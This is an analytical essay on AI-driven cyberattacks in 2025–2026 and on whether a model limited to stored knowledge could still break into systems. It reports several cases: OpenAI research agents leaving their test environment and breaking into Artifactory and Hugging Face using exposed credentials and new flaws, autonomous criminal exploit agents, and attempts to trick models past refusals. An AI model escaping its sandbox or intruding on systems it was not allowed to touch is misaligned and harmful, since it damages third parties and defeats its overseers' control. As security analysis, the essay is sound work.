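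It is unclear how much the system achieved. The server contained data stolen from victims, but NDTV points out that Google hasn't shown that any exploit from exploit_agent led to the theft. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attacker had used language models to automate the work through to "unauthorised access to organisations". She may know of evidence that Google hasn't published, or she may have been describing what the system was built to do. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in one of the system's configuration files called it a "pilot". Google hasn't said who ran it or how many victims there were.

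There are better figures for an attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Attackers exploited two flaws in it as zero-days in late August 2026. According to Riley, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure, and an attacker who had probably done the same attacked four days after disclosure. The security company GreyNoise, whose findings NDTV reports, counted at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents and took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first real victim. The attacker also obtained credentials from 280 victims.

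By then, the attacker could start from the disclosure instead of having to discover the flaws. Many of the 395 organisations may have been patching at an ordinary pace, since four days is far less than the typical delay in Verizon's data.

A model that is given knowledge of a flaw may still fail to write a working exploit. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws. People then posted hundreds of exploits that didn't work, and Google thinks models probably wrote many of them. Vanderlee told Information Age that attackers will probably make up for a lower success rate by reaching more targets. That seems right for criminals who can try thousands of them.

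### The knowledge used at each stage

Stored knowledge presumably contributed to every stage of every case, because all the models had learned about common flaws and techniques in training. The table mentions it only where it may have mattered in a more specific way.

| Case | Studying the target | Getting in | Going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Inferred, with common tools | Known techniques, stored or looked up; details of the target inferred | Stolen credentials; the model inferred where they worked |
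| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | Unpublished | Valid credentials, plus a flaw that a model or a person inferred | No confirmed intrusion |
| OpenAI's agents leaving their test environment, July 2026 | Inferred, perhaps with hints stored in training | Inferred flaws in Artifactory | Inferred flaws, and notes from other agents |
| The same agents at Hugging Face | Looked up and inferred | Exposed credentials and inferred flaws | Stolen credentials, inferred flaws, and notes from other agents |
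| OpenAI's agents on 19 July 2026 | Inferred the Linux version | Already inside | A supplied exploit, adapted by inference |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Unpublished | Supplied patches; flaws and exploits inferred | Ready-made scripts, including password guessing |
| PaperCut campaign, 2026 | Target list made with models | Supplied disclosure; exploit probably inferred | Stolen credentials |

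Every row involves inference, including the rows with no new flaw. Agents had to work out which software a target was running, how its network was connected, or how to change a published exploit. Only the two rows about the July break-in and the row about the criminals' zero-day certainly involve a new flaw, and a person may have found the zero-day.

### Are old flaws the more efficient choice?

Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on N-days than to hunt for zero-days. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) explains that an attacker who starts from a patch has limited material to study, such as the old and new code, the update notes, published research and proofs of concept. Looking for an unknown flaw means searching much more widely.

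Google's other findings are consistent with this. John Hultquist, chief analyst of its threat-intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the AI attack tools Google has been tracking exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities". The FBI issued a warning about one of these tools, ARTEX, in November, after attackers had used it against targets including banks, government bodies and hospitals. The title of Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), refers to how little human direction the attacks now need, not to any dependence on new kinds of knowledge.

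The July break-in shows a limit of Google's suggestion, which applies to attackers who will accept any victim. A system like exploit_agent can start with a patch and look for anyone who hasn't installed it. OpenAI's agents had one particular barrier to get past, so the lower cost of exploiting N-days helped them only if that barrier had one. When OpenAI's Linux machines did have a disclosed flaw, on 19 July, agents used it. Both July episodes are consistent with an intruder using a known flaw if it can find one and looking for a new one if it can't.

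N-days may not always be cheaper, either, so Google was right to write "may". OpenAI's search for new Linux flaws cost less per working exploit than Xiao and colleagues' tests on disclosed Windows flaws, though OpenAI used a newer model and had the source code. A zero-day also works on fully patched systems, which can justify a higher price.

### Which intrusions come to light

These cases are a biased sample, partly because most were discovered when an attacker was careless or conspicuous. Anthropic could see only what people did with Claude, and the espionage group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and it linked the May zero-day to AI largely because nobody had cleaned up the script. Infosecurity Magazine reports that current AI attack tools generally sacrifice stealth for speed.

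A careful group that ran a model on its own computers and cleaned up its code would leave few of these signs. A victim might notice the break-in but find no evidence that an AI system was involved. As with Mandiant's sample, zero-days may well make up a larger share of the missing cases than of the known ones.

Publicity probably has the opposite effect, because an AI company or security company has more reason to write about a zero-day or an autonomous attack than about a model that helped someone log in with a bought password. Google and Anthropic also sell products they recommend for defence. Routine intrusions with AI help may therefore be much more common than this list implies.

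OpenAI's agents are also unusual, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, had switched off some safeguards, and had set it hacking tasks. Criminals couldn't buy access to that model, and few would have had as much computing power to use on a single barrier. The July break-in is therefore good evidence of what such a system can do, but not of what attackers were doing that summer.

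## Would a model that could not extend its knowledge still get in?

In all of these intrusions, the AI systems could learn as they went along. There are several ways to cut a model off from new knowledge, and most of them leave it able to break in. So even if language models can't produce new knowledge at all, as some researchers hold, they may still be a threat to a well-kept system.

### The argument that such a model is safe

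The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) announced research by computer scientists at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to the announcement, language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, so they remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". After thousands of experiments, the team concluded that apparent new skills came from memory, fluency in language and the ability to follow instructions and examples.

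Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, calls what models do "approximate retrieval" in the abstract of his talk *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* In Communications of the ACM, he describes testing whether GPT-4 had really become better at planning. Its performance fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects in the test problems, a change that doesn't affect ordinary planning software.

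*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. They describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative" because it learns statistical associations from existing data. They argue that people form theories about causes and use them to choose experiments, which produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight, which its inventors pursued despite little encouragement from the available evidence.

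None of these writers was discussing break-ins, and the Bath team accepted that people could misuse the models. Applied to secured systems, their view gives an argument like this:

1. A language model can retrieve what was in its training data but can't create new knowledge.
2. Defenders can learn about any flaw or exploit that was in the training data.
3. The owner of a secured system has fixed every flaw that defenders know about.
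4. Once those flaws are fixed, an intruder can get in only by using a flaw or method that nobody has published.
5. Therefore, a language model can't get into a secured system.

The conclusion follows, but its assumptions about owners don't hold for most real systems. The organisations in Verizon's data had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. Intruders also get in with stolen or factory-set passwords, which patches don't change. A defender of the argument could limit it to fully patched and hardened systems whose staff never give away a password. Whether a model could break into those systems depends on whether it can create knowledge.

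In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley (2025) defines knowledge as justified true belief and argues that a model can provide a belief of this kind that nobody has had before. By that standard, a model creates knowledge whenever it works out which program an unfamiliar server is running. Felin and Holweg mean something stricter by new knowledge, but an intruder often needs only the kind Masley describes.

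Felin and Holweg's contrast also fits security work less well than it fits the history of flight. When Mythos Preview forms a hypothesis about a flaw, it runs the program to test it and, as Carlini and colleagues describe, sometimes adds its own code to see what is happening inside. This is directed experimentation on a small scale, and it produces new data. The hypotheses probably do come from patterns in old code, as Felin and Holweg could reply, but an intruder only has to be right about one program, not overturn accepted science.

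Kambhampati's result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns GPT-4, a much older model. When Liang and colleagues disguised the names in real programs, GPT-5.1-Codex found almost as many flaws as before. Reading code is a different task from making plans, so this doesn't refute Kambhampati, but GPT-5.1-Codex showed no sign of the collapse he saw in GPT-4.

### Four ways to stop a model learning

"Can't extend its knowledge" can mean at least four things. In the table, each model has all the restrictions of the models above it.

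| Model | Added restriction | How it can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Its training has ended, so its weights (the numbers that store what it learned) no longer change | By looking things up, keeping notes and making inferences |
| Offline | It can't look up anything beyond the target and the files it starts with | By keeping notes and making inferences |
| Forgetful | It can't carry anything over from one session to the next | By making inferences within a session |
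| Recall-only | It can't reach any conclusion that it didn't already have stored | It can't |

Commercial models are normally frozen, since a conversation doesn't change their weights. Nearly all the successes in earlier sections came from frozen models. The possible exception is the research model in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI was still training in the weeks before the break-in.

The Bath team's claim that models can't learn independently is most plausible as a claim about frozen weights. But their explanation of what models can do relies heavily on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as inferring "new patterns and concepts" from the prompt without retraining. As an agent works, the program running it adds the output of each command to the prompt. A frozen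 model can therefore learn the layout of a company's network and use it for the rest of the session, which is as long as an intruder needs it, even though the model forgets it afterwards.

### What an offline model can do

Offline models have found and exploited previously unknown flaws in isolated tests, including the FreeBSD flaw that gave full control of a server. They had the source code, but an intruder attacking open-source software would have it too.

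Anthropic has also run its models on a benchmark of about a thousand open-source projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gained control of none. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but all ten targets were fully patched, so looking up old exploits would have been little help.

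The user doesn't have to supply the missing expertise either. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote system, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote, and the engineers work at an AI company, but it suggests the model didn't depend on hints from a security expert.

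Being offline hinders a model more when a flaw was disclosed after its training ended. In their Windows tests, Xiao and colleagues gave the models Microsoft's patches and advisories. Without those, a model would have had to search the whole Windows kernel for each flaw. In the PaperCut campaign, an attacker who started from the disclosure attacked within four days. An offline model would have had to discover the flaws by itself, which is possible but usually slower and more expensive.

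However, a criminal can download an advisory and paste it into the prompt of a model that has no internet access. Removing that access therefore offers much more protection against an agent acting on its own than against a person who wants to break in.

### What a forgetful model can do

A model that remembers nothing between sessions would be worse at long operations, because it would have to start studying the network again each time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied partly on notes that earlier agents had left, and Rob Joyce's hackers needed a kind of memory to study a network for as long as they did.

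But many of the hardest steps fit into one session. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw didn't need the results of the other runs. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox tests, Mythos Preview needed at most about 12 hours to turn a patch into a working exploit. The PaperCut attacker started with an empty workspace and had a first victim in less than four hours.

Making an agent forget is also hard, because its notes are ordinary files. The operator would have to erase everything the agent could write to, including on other people's machines. A human attacker could also save the notes and give them back to the agent at the start of the next session.

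### Why a recall-only model could hardly attack anything

Suppose a recall-only model has memorized that version 3 of the library's catalogue program is missing the login check, and the library's page displays "version 3" at the bottom. To use that fact, the model would have to infer that this library has the flaw, which it can't do because that conclusion wasn't in its training data. It could reproduce the exploit, or send the same attack to every address on the internet, but it couldn't choose a target or adapt to one.

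A model that couldn't draw a conclusion from a document it had just read would also fail at most other work, such as summarising a contract or correcting a student's program. Nobody would have much reason to build one, except perhaps as a search engine.

Some evidence suggests that training can damage in-context learning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a model after abruptly switching the language of its training text. In-context learning collapsed almost entirely within the first 2,000 training steps. The model still learned to predict text in the new language, but it did not develop the more advanced abilities the researchers were looking for. So a developer might remove in-context learning, but would probably lose most of what makes the model useful.

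The safety argument holds only if models can do no more than recall what they learned in training, but much of the evidence for it shows only that they cannot permanently learn anything new afterward. The essay *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* criticizes people for using the claim that models only remix their training data to produce "false reassurance". That criticism seems fair for computer security, because a model that cannot learn permanently can still work out how to break into a particular system.

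### An intruder that only observes and matches

A slightly less restricted model could infer which exploit to use by identifying the program and version a target was running and comparing them with the flaws it remembered. It couldn't adapt an exploit that failed or look for a flaw it didn't already know.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows that even this much reasoning can be unnecessary. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment. People had done all the reasoning in advance, so the worm carried a finished exploit for a flaw in Windows and used it on every machine it could reach. Xiao and colleagues note that it struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, so every victim running a version covered by that fix could have been safe.

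The WannaCry worm carried an exact copy of its exploit, so its success doesn't show that a model could break into systems from memory. A model would have to reproduce the exploit from what it learned in training, and an exploit with one wrong number may do nothing. A model given a folder of ready-made exploits is much more like the worm, but then the knowledge comes from the folder rather than the model's memory.

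The best evidence that a model that could not extend its knowledge would fail to get in comes from Fang and colleagues' *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Two scanners exploited none of the paper's 15 flaws, though the researchers couldn't run them on every flaw. Such scanners mainly test for known problems or run ready-made attacks. An intruder that can only match known exploits to targets can't use a public flaw until somebody has turned it into an exploit that works without adjustment.

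WannaCry and the scanners differed mostly in their targets. The worm had one very good exploit and could try it on an enormous number of similar machines. The scanners had many attacks, but the researchers had chosen the 15 flaws in advance. Intruders are in the worm's position if they will accept any victim, but closer to the scanners' if they want a particular one.

### The odds of finding one open flaw

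Suppose a model knows *n* old flaws, each has a probability *p* of being open on a given target, and they are independent, so finding one closed does not change the odds for the others. The model fails only if all *n* are closed, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an intruder knows 50 flaws, each open on 2% of targets, the chance that at least one is open on a given target is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance falls to 22% if each flaw is open on 0.5% of targets, and to about 5% at 0.1%. So an owner who closes 98% of known flaws may think the system is well protected, even though an intruder who knows 50 flaws would get in more often than not.

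These numbers assume that the model can exploit every open flaw it knows. If it can exploit only one in four, because it remembers the rest badly, the effective probability for each flaw drops from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance of getting in drops from 64% to 22%. Knowing 200 flaws instead of 50 would bring that chance back to within a percentage point of 64%. Models have read a great deal about security. Felin and Holweg cite an estimate of 13 trillion tokens (roughly words) for the training data of models in early 2024, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read.

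The number of possible victims matters even more. An intruder with a 5% chance against each of 100 companies will get into five of them on average, and has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. A criminal gang can still profit from attacking careful owners at those odds, while a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry would fail 19 times out of 20.

### How stored knowledge goes stale

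The chance that an old flaw is still open falls as owners install patches. An offline model can't make up for this, because it gets no information about new flaws. The table uses invented rates, with each of 50 flaws open on 2% of targets when the model's training ends and that share halving every six months.

| Time since training ended | Each flaw open on | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
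| None | 2% of targets | 64% |
| 6 months | 1% | 39% |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 years | 0.125% | 6% |
| 3 years | 0.03% | 2% |

On these assumptions, an intruder that relies on memory loses most of its advantage in a year. A model that can look things up avoids this loss because it can read about the thousands of new flaws that become public every month. A developer can also train a successor to an offline model on newer material, which restores the advantage, so defenders are protected only as long as attackers have to use the old model.

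Real patching probably doesn't follow such a smooth curve. Most owners who install a patch do so within weeks or months, and some machines never get it. On a hospital scanner that nobody has updated since 2022, every flaw published since then is still open, so a model's knowledge of those flaws still applies. Knowledge of factory-set passwords also remains useful, because they don't expire.

### When flaws aren't independent

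The formula is wrong because open flaws tend to cluster on those neglected machines. An owner who missed one patch has probably missed others.

Suppose a tenth of owners are negligent and leave each of the 50 flaws open with a probability of 20%, while everyone else has fixed all of them. Each flaw is still open on 2% of targets, but the chance of getting into a randomly chosen target is only about 10%, because an intruder can get into almost all of the negligent owners' systems and none of the others. In the most extreme case, 2% of owners have all 50 flaws and the rest have none, and the chance is 2%.

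Dependence can also raise the intruder's chance. A company that has bought one brand of firewall usually doesn't run a competitor's. If 50 products each ran on a different 2% of targets, and each product had one open flaw, the intruder could get into every target. So if we know only that each flaw is open on 2% of targets, the intruder's chance could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

Clustering is probably the stronger effect across companies, which would make 64% too high an estimate for an average company. But a large company may have thousands of machines managed by several teams, and one neglected server can be enough for an intruder to get a foothold.

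The formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If the owner notices each attempt with an independent probability of 5%, an intruder who tries all 50 exploits has a 92% chance of being noticed at least once. An intruder who first identifies the software may need to try only two or three, so avoiding notice is one practical advantage of inference even when every exploit is old. WannaCry could spread without such inference because a worm can succeed even if it is noticed.

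### Taking knowledge out of a model

The restrictions so far stop a model from gaining knowledge. Developers can also try to reduce what it already knows. With data filtering, they remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data. With unlearning, they train a finished model further to make it worse at reproducing that material.

Both should help most against an intruder that only matches, because the list in the calculation gets shorter if the model has never read about a flaw or can no longer reproduce the exploit. They should help much less against a model that can infer, because most of what it needs isn't specific to attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A filter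 would have to remove a good deal of ordinary knowledge about how programs fail, which programmers also need.

A user may be able to supply the knowledge a model is missing. When Zhu and colleagues took away their agents' documents on web flaws, the agents succeeded less often. This suggests that removing knowledge can weaken an attacker considerably, but also that a handful of documents can restore much of what is missing. Filtering therefore works best when the model is also offline and its user isn't trying to help it attack.

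There is little public evidence on how well filtered or unlearned models break into real systems. Researchers have often measured unlearning with multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A model that does worse on these questions may still find a flaw if given the source code and several hours to experiment, so a convincing test would use tasks like those in *ExploitGym*.

OpenAI's published protections against the misuse of Astra leave the knowledge in the model and try to keep people from using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists training the model to refuse, classifiers that look for harmful use, later detection of abuse, and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep rephrasing a request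 may need to get past the refusals only once, though the classifiers might still catch the attempt.

This choice makes sense for a company that wants defenders to use the same abilities, because a model that no longer had knowledge of how exploits work would be no use to them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI now offers vetted customers a model built specifically to find and exploit flaws.

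### How OpenAI ranks the danger

OpenAI's own safety rules don't treat a model as harmless just because it lacks new ideas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking ability that call for extra precautions, and a model can reach either level in two ways:

| Level | One way to reach it | The other way |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
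| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help | Devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets from only a general goal |

The High level covers models that remove bottlenecks limiting the scale of attacks. A model could reach it without finding a zero-day if it could run whole operations using stolen passwords and disclosed flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later described the level slightly differently, as the ability either to build working remote zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model can meet the second of these criteria without a zero-day.

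The Critical level depends much more on novelty. The framework treats new kinds of operation, including those using new zero-days, as generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Defenders can't prepare for a particular flaw they don't know about. However, the threshold doesn't specify whether a "novel" strategy must be new to the world or only to the model, a distinction Boden draws between two kinds of creativity.

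The framework also sets a very high bar for harm, so it can't settle whether a model could get into an ordinary company. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks only risks beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021. A repeat of WannaCry with the same exploit might not qualify, since people managed it without AI, but a model might qualify if it let many more people launch such attacks or made them far cheaper.

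OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was preparing for each new model to reach High. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it gave Astra that rating.

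OpenAI based the rating on automated benchmarks and expert tests. In the expert tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, opening a web page was enough to let the model run commands on the machine. Astra also found and used two zero-days during a test meant to measure its skill with disclosed flaws.

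Finding some zero-days isn't enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, although it built exploits for Linux and was one of the models that used unreported flaws to break into Hugging Face. The difference between High and Critical seems to depend on how many hardened systems a model can defeat and how much help it needs.

GPT-6 Cyber, released to selected customers on 5 November, also has a Critical rating. According to CNA, OpenAI counts 588 of the 948 exploitable Linux flaws the model found as previously unknown. That is the number left after subtracting the 61 that Linux's developers had patched and the 299 that people were publicly reporting and discussing, so "previously unknown" seems to mean that OpenAI found no patch or public report. Somebody could still have found some of these flaws and kept them secret. Mozilla provided some outside confirmation for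 the Firefox flaws the model found. It classified 81 of the previously unknown ones as high severity and began releasing fixes.

Most of these tests gave the model source code, which an intruder attacking a company's private software may not have. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in tests without source code. The article calls this figure "recall", a standard term for the share of existing flaws found, unrelated to memory. Without source code, a model has to send requests, study the replies and revise its guesses, so a model limited to what it already knew could find very little.

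The thresholds may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework.
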